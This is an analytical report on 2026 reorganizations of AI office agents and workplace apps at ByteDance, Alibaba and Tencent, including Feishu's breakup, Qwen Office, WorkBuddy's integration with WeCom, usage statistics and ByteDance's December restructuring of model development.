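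Wu and Ma's *Former DingTalk CEO Wuzhao's desk has already been cleared out* gives Chen Yusen's age as 34. He had founded the cybersecurity company Chaitin at 22, and Alibaba later bought it. By June 2026 he was running an app that companies expect to stay stable for years. In February he had predicted that software would become almost disposable, because people could generate an agent for their own way of working, use it for a while and then make a new one.

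In early July, Alibaba moved QoderWork and about a dozen employees out of the Qoder team and combined them with Wukong and MuleRun under Chen. Most of the move to DingTalk's Hangzhou offices took a week. Merging the products took longer because they had different technical foundations, users and accounts. Alibaba chose QoderWork as the base for the combined product. On July 24, TechNode's *Alibaba reportedly tests standalone Qwen Office product* (2026) reported that the company was testing it internally. Qwen Office opened to the public on August 3, three weeks before Doubao Work.

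新立场 describes Alibaba as concentrating power over office work and ByteDance as dividing it. This is fair for product development but less so for sales. 潮涌AI reports that Qwen Office's product team belonged to DingTalk while Alibaba Cloud sold the product, much like ByteDance's split between Doubao and Volcano Engine. Alibaba also reportedly told its cloud business not to poach DingTalk's staff during the merger, so it probably expected some friction between the two businesses.

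Alibaba priced Qwen Office to compete with Tencent's WorkBuddy, but reports differ on how much less it cost. 潮涌AI puts the difference at 5% to 15%, while 中国企业家 puts it at 5 to 15 yuan on two of the plans. Companies may not have paid any less, because the standard business plan for each product reportedly cost 198 yuan per seat per month.

On December 9, Alibaba created an Enterprise AI division within ATH for Qwen Office, DingTalk, Qoder and Lingyang, a unit that helps companies analyze their data. *阿里成立企业AI事业部，整合千问办公、钉钉、Qoder、瓴羊团队* (陈, 2026) reports that Chen Yusen heads the division. Ding Yu runs product development for Qwen Office and Qoder and also reports to Alibaba's chief technology officer. Peng Xinyu is building a new technical service team. The announcement does not mention salespeople, so Alibaba Cloud may still sell Qwen Office.

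### Whether agents change the verdict on 2020

Both 钛媒体 and 郭静 argue that agents have made this kind of integration necessary. To order laptops for an employee, for example, an agent needs the employee's budget and the rules for who must approve the purchase. DingTalk holds those approval rules. In 2020, a company could buy cloud computing without needing its approval rules in the same system.

That change makes "premature" a reasonable verdict on the timing of the 2020 plan. But Alibaba also changed DingTalk's main partner, from the business that rents out servers to the team that builds the models. ATH included the business that sells model access, but not Alibaba Cloud as a whole. In 2020, Alibaba may therefore have chosen the wrong partner for DingTalk as well as the wrong time.

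Like Feishu, DingTalk lets outside agents connect through a command-line interface. The version it released on July 30, the day ByteDance broke up Feishu, covers more than 2,500 DingTalk functions. Since outside agents can connect this way, agents are a better reason to connect DingTalk to AI models than to put both under one manager.

### WorkBuddy and QClaw

新立场, citing the news outlet 晚点, reports that a few employees working on CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding tool, built an early version of WorkBuddy over a weekend in January 2026. After seeing Claude Cowork, an office agent from the American company Anthropic, they reused CodeBuddy's infrastructure and replaced its programming terms with language office workers would understand.

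Tencent launched WorkBuddy, a workplace AI agent, on March 9. It runs on the user's computer and can switch between models from several companies, including DeepSeek and Tencent, according to TechNode's *Tencent launches OpenClaw-like workplace AI agent WorkBuddy* (2026). By the next day, Tencent was testing QClaw, another agent that runs on the user's computer. CnTechPost's *Tencent expands desktop AI lineup with QClaw following WorkBuddy debut* (2026) reports that people could control QClaw through WeChat, Tencent's messaging app.

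Tencent soon favored WorkBuddy. In April, Tencent Cloud created Cloud Product Department 6 to develop and sell WorkBuddy and CodeBuddy, and put its chief technology officer, Wang Huixing, in charge. On July 20, Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into that department but kept QClaw available.

Pony Ma (Ma Huateng), Tencent's chief executive, may have overseen WorkBuddy personally. 中国企业家 repeats media reports that he did and that Tencent treated it as a "super project", but it doesn't name the outlets. *WorkBuddy独自领跑的七个月，腾讯错过了什么？* (新立场, 2026) reports that Ma told a staff meeting on January 26 that Tencent should plan its models and AI products together, with teams lending each other staff and designing products jointly.

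Tencent was spending heavily on AI at the time. Yicai Global reports that five new AI products, including WorkBuddy and QClaw, reduced its adjusted operating profit by 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026. WorkBuddy can't account for much of that, because it launched only three weeks before the quarter ended.

### What 20.97 million visits measure

The research firm Analysys counted just over 60 million visits to 17 office agents on personal computers in June 2026. Tencent's WorkBuddy ranked first with 20.97 million, about a third of the total. Tencent's four products on the list had 32.6 million visits, ByteDance's two had 14.4 million and Alibaba's two had 9.2 million.

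The figure counts visits rather than users, so one person who opened WorkBuddy once every working day would account for more than 20 visits a month. It doesn't show whether the agent finished a task, whether the result was any good or whether anyone paid for it. It excludes phone use, and the only ByteDance products it includes are TRAE and Coze, so it reveals little about the AI that employees used inside Feishu. It also includes tools for programmers, which aren't quite office software. The June count was too early to include Qwen Office or Doubao Work.

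QuestMobile, another research firm, counted 6.58 million people using WorkBuddy's PC program in July, an average of 19 times each. That comes to about 125 million uses, six times the number of visits Analysys had counted a month earlier. WorkBuddy was growing, but not fast enough to explain the difference, so the two firms must have counted different things. Both ranked it first, which is fairly good evidence that it led the desktop market that summer.

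中国企业家 gives a much higher figure of more than 13 million daily users in July, about twice as many people as QuestMobile counted over the whole month. Use outside the PC program could explain some of the difference, but 钛媒体's *腾讯 WorkBuddy，学不会豆包工作？* puts the daily audience in late August in the millions and reports nothing close to 13 million. The 13 million figure is probably a mistake.

In October, Tencent reported that WorkBuddy had handled 9 billion task requests since March, according to IT168's *腾讯WorkBuddy企业版发布四大能力升级，加速企业级市场布局* (2026). In November it claimed that WorkBuddy provided more tokens than any other single AI product in China, though 凤凰网科技 notes that Tencent had not explained how it counted them. Neither requests nor tokens measure how much useful work the agent completed.

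### Connecting WorkBuddy to WeCom

Tencent's older workplace app, WeCom (企业微信), handles chat and meetings among colleagues. Its particular strength is that employees can also use it to serve customers on WeChat. Tencent says this reaches 750 million WeChat users a day. Tencent kept WeCom in its WeChat group and WorkBuddy in its cloud group.

In August, WorkBuddy still could not read an employee's WeCom chats unless the employee supplied them. On August 25, the day ByteDance launched Doubao Work, Tang Daosheng, the head of the cloud group, told staff that teams were working to connect WorkBuddy with WeCom, Tencent's online documents and other products. Three days later, 钛媒体 predicted that Tencent would inevitably merge WorkBuddy with WeCom or another of these products.

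Tencent connected WeCom and WorkBuddy without merging their teams. From October 14, WorkBuddy appeared in WeCom's contact list, where employees could message it like a colleague. With a company's permission, it could use WeCom's messages, documents, meetings and stored files. IT168's *腾讯AI办公再进一步，企业微信与WorkBuddy 深度联合* (2026) reports that the two products shared WeCom accounts and that administrators could set access limits, manage usage and buy computing capacity in one place.

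新立场 thinks Tencent acted late because the two groups had different priorities. The cloud group wanted to give WorkBuddy access to more data, while the WeChat group had to protect WeCom's reliability and its customers' trust. This is plausible, but even a single manager would have had good reason to be cautious with customer data. Tencent was also only seven weeks behind Doubao Work, and ByteDance had begun linking Doubao to Feishu before its merger.

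Two separate groups at Tencent agreed on shared accounts, permissions and administrative controls, much the same features that connect Doubao Work to Feishu. ByteDance could therefore have connected its products without a merger, though a merger may have helped it move faster.

### The three companies compared

The table shows ByteDance's structure after July 30, Alibaba's after December 9 and Tencent's after October 14. Some reporting lines are inferences. For example, Alibaba's announcement doesn't name Chen Yusen's manager, but Eddie Wu leads the group that contains Chen's division.

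| | ByteDance | Alibaba | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading office agent | Doubao Work | Qwen Office | WorkBuddy |
| Older workplace app | Feishu: product team joined Doubao; sales staff joined Volcano Engine | DingTalk: in the same division as Qwen Office | WeCom: stayed in the WeChat group |
| Who sells to companies | Creativity Service Platform | Alibaba Cloud sold Qwen Office in July; no later change announced | Tencent Cloud sells WorkBuddy |
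| From the older app's head to the chief executive | Probably three steps | Probably one step | Probably two steps, through the head of the WeChat group |

Feishu is the furthest from its chief executive in the reporting line, and DingTalk is the closest. At Alibaba, the head of the older app took over the new agent, while at ByteDance the head of the AI assistant took over the older app. DingTalk's higher position doesn't mean that Alibaba values it more, since Chen Yusen came from MuleRun and also runs Qwen Office. The number of reporting steps is also only a rough guide to how much attention a chief executive gives a product. If Ma does oversee WorkBuddy himself, he gives it more time than its place in the cloud group suggests.

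### Built into an office app, or separate from it

On July 31, 潮涌AI contrasted the AI built into Feishu with separate desktop agents from Tencent and Alibaba. That was a fair comparison of the products each company was promoting that week.

But the contrast was already incomplete. ByteDance had a desktop agent, TRAE Work, and Alibaba had planned since March to put Wukong inside DingTalk. Alibaba also intended to add Qwen Office to DingTalk after releasing the desktop version, according to 中国企业家. The contrast became much weaker on August 25, when ByteDance launched Doubao Work both as a desktop program and inside Feishu. Tencent also offered both forms after it added WorkBuddy to WeCom's contact list in October.

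A more lasting difference is how much each agent depends on its owner's other products. Doubao Work depends on them most, as it is tied to both Doubao's models and Feishu. People can sign in to Qwen Office with either a phone number or a DingTalk account, so they can use it without DingTalk. WorkBuddy can receive and answer messages through Feishu and DingTalk as well as WeCom, so a company that uses DingTalk can add WorkBuddy without changing its office app. At Tencent's conference on October 29, Wang Huixing said customers could replace parts of the system and would keep their own data.

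## How the structure changed from August to December 2026

As far as published reports show, ByteDance did not move either half of Feishu again in 2026, but it changed much of the rest of the company. Between August and November, it rebuilt its model teams and moved the engineers who run its model-sales service. On December 8, its chief executive, Liang Rubo, took charge of model development.

### Changes to the model teams and Doubao's chat staff

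In August, Seed's foundation-model team formed four departments: Pretrain Data, Horizon RL, Product Posttrain-Work and Product Posttrain-Chat (TechNode, *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans*, 2026). In pretraining, a model learns from a huge amount of data, and post-training adapts it to particular uses. The Work department focuses on business applications and agents for products such as Doubao and Dola, while the Chat department handles conversation with consumers. Until then, according to reports repeated by 每日经济新闻, Seed had divided its teams by type of data, such as text or images.

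Neither account mentions former Feishu staff, but the change still matters to them because Doubao Work, the office agent ByteDance launched that month, depends on how well Doubao's models handle office tasks.

In September ByteDance began to cut Doubao's chat staff, shrinking the Chat department it had created a month earlier. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), citing the news outlet 晚点 (LatePost), reports that ByteDance was halving a team of about 50 people who worked on chat strategy and evaluation. Some of those cut were to join Feishu or the teams working on earning money from Doubao, and others might lose their jobs, so Feishu would gain at most about 25 people.

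Seed added a department for model safety and alignment in October, as TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) reports. This had no obvious effect on Feishu, but a change in November affected the organization that sells it.

Volcano Engine offers its models to customers through Volcano Ark (火山方舟). In November, according to 钛媒体, ByteDance moved Ark's engineers into a new Seed department and renamed the rest of the service Seed MaaS. Wu Di heads both parts. The July reorganization had kept Volcano Engine's salespeople under the same boss as the engineers behind their products, but the November change probably ended that for model sales. 钛媒体 does not name Wu Di's manager, so it is unclear how much control Tan Dai, the head of the Creativity Service Platform, kept over his fastest-growing business.

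### The report that Xie Xin was leaving

On November 20 the technology outlet 鞭牛士 reported that Xie Xin, the head of Feishu, and Kelly Zhang (张楠), who ran the video editor CapCut and the video generator Jimeng, would soon leave ByteDance. Feishu's former president Zhang Nan is a different person with the same Chinese name as Kelly Zhang.

The same day, ByteDance told 凤凰网科技 that the report was inaccurate, and several employees told the outlet that both executives were still listed in the company's internal directory. Xie called the story fake news and complained about the time he had wasted answering people. He changed his WeChat ID to say that the day's news was false, according to 第一财经.

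ByteDance correctly denied that Zhang was leaving the company, but 鞭牛士's report was partly right about her, because she did lose her business. The report had said that Zhi Ying, who ran products and operations at TikTok, would take over CapCut. By December 2, Zhi Ying had taken over and Zhang had become an adviser, according to an article by 彦飞 on 虎嗅.

Xie's own denial was much more forceful, and none of the coverage of the December changes mentions a new job for him. In November, 凤凰网科技 described him as running Feishu under Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao, and he was probably still doing so in December.

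彦飞 lists many other departures from ByteDance in the second half of the year. Shi Yang, who had run the coding tool TRAE, left in September and founded an office AI company with Fu Yue, a former head of training data. Investors valued the company at about $200 million after its first funding round. Xie is the only person from Feishu in the article, and he hadn't left. But the article covers well-known managers and researchers, so it doesn't show whether Feishu cut ordinary jobs after the breakup.

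### Liang takes over model development

Liang announced the largest changes in a letter to all staff on the evening of December 8. 证券时报 confirmed the main points with the company that night.

The first part covers what ByteDance calls its information platforms: Douyin, TikTok, the news app Toutiao, a novel-reading app and a short-drama app. Zhi Ying now coordinates their product strategy, Liu Zuotao runs their algorithms and Liang Yuming runs their engineering. Zhi and Liu report to Liang Rubo, and Liang Yuming reports to ByteDance's head of technology, Hong Dingkun.

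In the second part, which concerns AI, Liang became head of the Seed Model department while remaining chief executive. Nine people report directly to him there, including Wu Yonghui, who had led Seed, and the heads of the four departments from August, who had reported to Wu. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reports that Wu is staying.

In August, Liang had compared ByteDance's language models only with the best foreign ones. But The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division* describes his new role as part of an effort to catch up with rivals including the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told AI staff in November that the company would not reach the frontier before 2029 or 2030, according to 每日经济新闻. He named a shortage of training data as the main obstacle.

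钛媒体 reports that ByteDance's Seed also discussed distillation, a common shortcut in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one, and decided against it. Zhu Wenjia, one of the nine, said distillation was the easiest way to release a strong model within months, but that a team relying on it would not learn a complete method of its own. Putting Liang, the chief executive, in charge lets him decide quickly which projects get computing power and staff, but it does not produce more data.

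### Tan Dai and Xiao Mo are the same person

The letter also changed the reporting line of the Creativity Service Platform. Its head now reports to Liang, with dotted lines to Shou Zi Chew, TikTok's chief executive, and Zhang Lidong, the chairman of ByteDance's Beijing company.

Tan kept his job as head of the platform. The text that 凤凰网 republished lists the head as Xiao Mo (肖默), but 钛媒体 explains that this is Tan's 花名, a nickname he uses at work.

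Nicknames cause mistakes in coverage of ByteDance. The account 25号观察, also carried by 虎嗅, identifies Shi Guang, another of the nine people at Seed Model, as the researcher Zhou Chang. 彦飞 had reported six days earlier that Zhou left at the end of October, so one of the two reports must be wrong.

The evidence about Tan is much better. 每日经济新闻 and Z Finance's *字节回归创始人模式，梁汝波亲自挂帅Seed Model，核心业务收归职能化统筹* (2026) both name him as head of the platform and give the same three reporting lines as the letter gives for Xiao Mo. The letter also has no new post for Tan, which would be odd if Liang had just replaced the head of such an important business.

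The accounts describe Tan's reporting directly to Liang as new but do not name his previous manager. In July, he may have reported to Liang through another manager.

| Person | Manager before December 8 | Manager from December 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Tan Dai, head of the Creativity Service Platform | Not named in the reports | Liang Rubo, with dotted lines to Zhang Lidong and Shou Zi Chew |
| Wu Yonghui | Liang, as head of Seed | Liang, as one of nine people |
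| Heads of the four model departments | Wu Yonghui | Liang |
| Zhao Qi, head of Doubao | Probably Zhu Jun | No change announced |
| Xie Xin, head of Feishu | Zhao Qi | No change announced |

Z Finance says Tan's new reporting lines are meant to speed up growth in AI sales to businesses and bring closer cooperation with other departments. 黄青春 thinks the dotted lines should help Tan reach customers and resources in China through Zhang and abroad through Chew. For example, a retailer that advertises on Douyin might also want an office app or access to a model, and Zhang could ask the people who already deal with that retailer to introduce Tan's staff. A dotted line gives Tan no authority over those people, so he still depends on Zhang's help.

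Tan's direct reporting line to Liang may matter more. 钛媒体 points out that Volcano Engine learns from its customers where the models fail in real work. Tan and the people who train the models now have the same manager, who can make fixing a customer's problem a priority for the next version.

### The case for organizing by function

Liang mainly argues in the letter that ByteDance should organize product and technology work by function instead of by business unit, so that one engineering team and one algorithm team each serve several products.

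ByteDance already had some teams of this kind. The user-growth team Zhao once ran served Toutiao, Douyin and other apps, according to an August profile by 字母榜 on 凤凰网科技.

Liang presents this as a return to the company's early practice, summed up in the motto "develop a company as a product". The main departure from that practice was presumably the business-unit structure he introduced in 2021, though he does not name it.

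His reason for going back is that ByteDance's products increasingly need the same things. In his account, the information platforms, Doubao, Jimeng and model sales all use large-scale computation to produce intelligence. They share several layers of technology:

- computing research and the scheduling of computing resources
- model algorithms, data, and efficient training and operation of models
- the ways people interact with AI, along with accounts, payments, tokens and data platforms

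A chip processing a free Doubao user's request cannot serve a paying Volcano Engine customer at the same time. If each business owned its chips, one could have idle chips while another turned customers away. A single team can move computing capacity between businesses, and if it finds a way to run models with fewer chips, every product benefits.

Liang expects shared teams to develop deeper expertise and to lower the cost of each additional product. 黄青春 agrees there was waste to remove, writing that Douyin, TikTok, Toutiao and other apps had each built their own teams and duplicated one another's work. Neither gives a figure for the savings. Liang also cites Apple and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, as companies organized by function. Both are imperfect models for ByteDance because they sell a narrower range of products than ByteDance, which has video apps, online shopping, cloud computing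 and an AI assistant.

One drawback of a functional structure is that the head of a product no longer controls everyone needed to improve it. If Toutiao and Douyin both want changes to their recommendations in the same week, Liu has to choose between them, and a product manager who disagrees may have to appeal to Liang. The letter lists 13 people who report directly to Liang, nine of them at Seed Model, so he has many disputes to settle on top of developing a model.

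Liang did not apply the principle everywhere. ByteDance is keeping its business lines relatively independent, according to a 界面新闻 report carried by 虎嗅. The product teams for Douyin and TikTok still report to Zhang Lidong and Chew, with only secondary reporting lines to Zhi. Liang also wants to keep a few small teams for new ideas and to let operations and legal compliance differ by market.

### How the breakup of Feishu fits

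The July breakup looks like an early use of the same principle, because ByteDance separated Feishu's staff by type of work. 钛媒体 treats the July changes as a prelude to December and sees a steady move toward central control, from the breakup through the August and November changes at Seed. 每日经济新闻 also mentions the breakup in its report on the letter.

Liang does not make this connection himself. He doesn't mention Feishu, Xie or the July reorganization in the published letter. He comes closest when he lists "coding and office work" among the areas that improve as computation grows.

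Liang also writes that ByteDance has been shrinking its 异构业务 (businesses that differ in kind from the main ones), splitting them up or turning them into subsidiaries. He probably wasn't referring to Feishu, even though it was split up, because in September he had promised to invest more in business products and had given Feishu a central role in them.

The sales side of the breakup fits the principle well, because one organization now sells products that several teams build. The product side fits less well, because Feishu's product managers joined the Doubao team, under Doubao's head, rather than a company-wide product department like the one Zhi now runs for the information platforms. For them, the July reorganization was closer to an ordinary merger of two businesses.

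The letter is also weak evidence of what ByteDance was thinking in July. Liang wrote it more than four months later, and the company's July statement did not describe the breakup as a return to functions. ByteDance may have broken up Feishu for more practical reasons and settled on the general principle afterward.

### Zhao Qi, Doubao and Flow

Liang announced no change for Zhao or for Flow, the division that builds Doubao. He did not name either in the letter, nor Flow's head, Zhu Jun, and he mentioned Doubao only as one of the businesses that share technology. On November 20, 鞭牛士 still described Zhu as head of Flow. Xie probably still reported to Zhao, and Zhao to Zhu.

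Z Finance reported, in an article listed on 虎嗅, that Lu You would step down as head of Doubao's consumer product. During the Double 11 shopping festival in November, Doubao began sending large numbers of users to Douyin's online store, and it later added a permanent shopping section. 彦飞 takes the shopping features as a sign of pressure to earn money. He adds that Doubao's office products face considerable difficulties and will need a long time to show results, but he gives no figures.

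The December letter changed Doubao's position indirectly, because the people who train its models now report straight to the chief executive. If Zhao wants a model that makes fewer mistakes in long office tasks, he has to persuade a department that Liang runs. The new reporting line could bring Doubao Work more attention from the top of the company, but Zhao would compete for it with every other product that uses the models.
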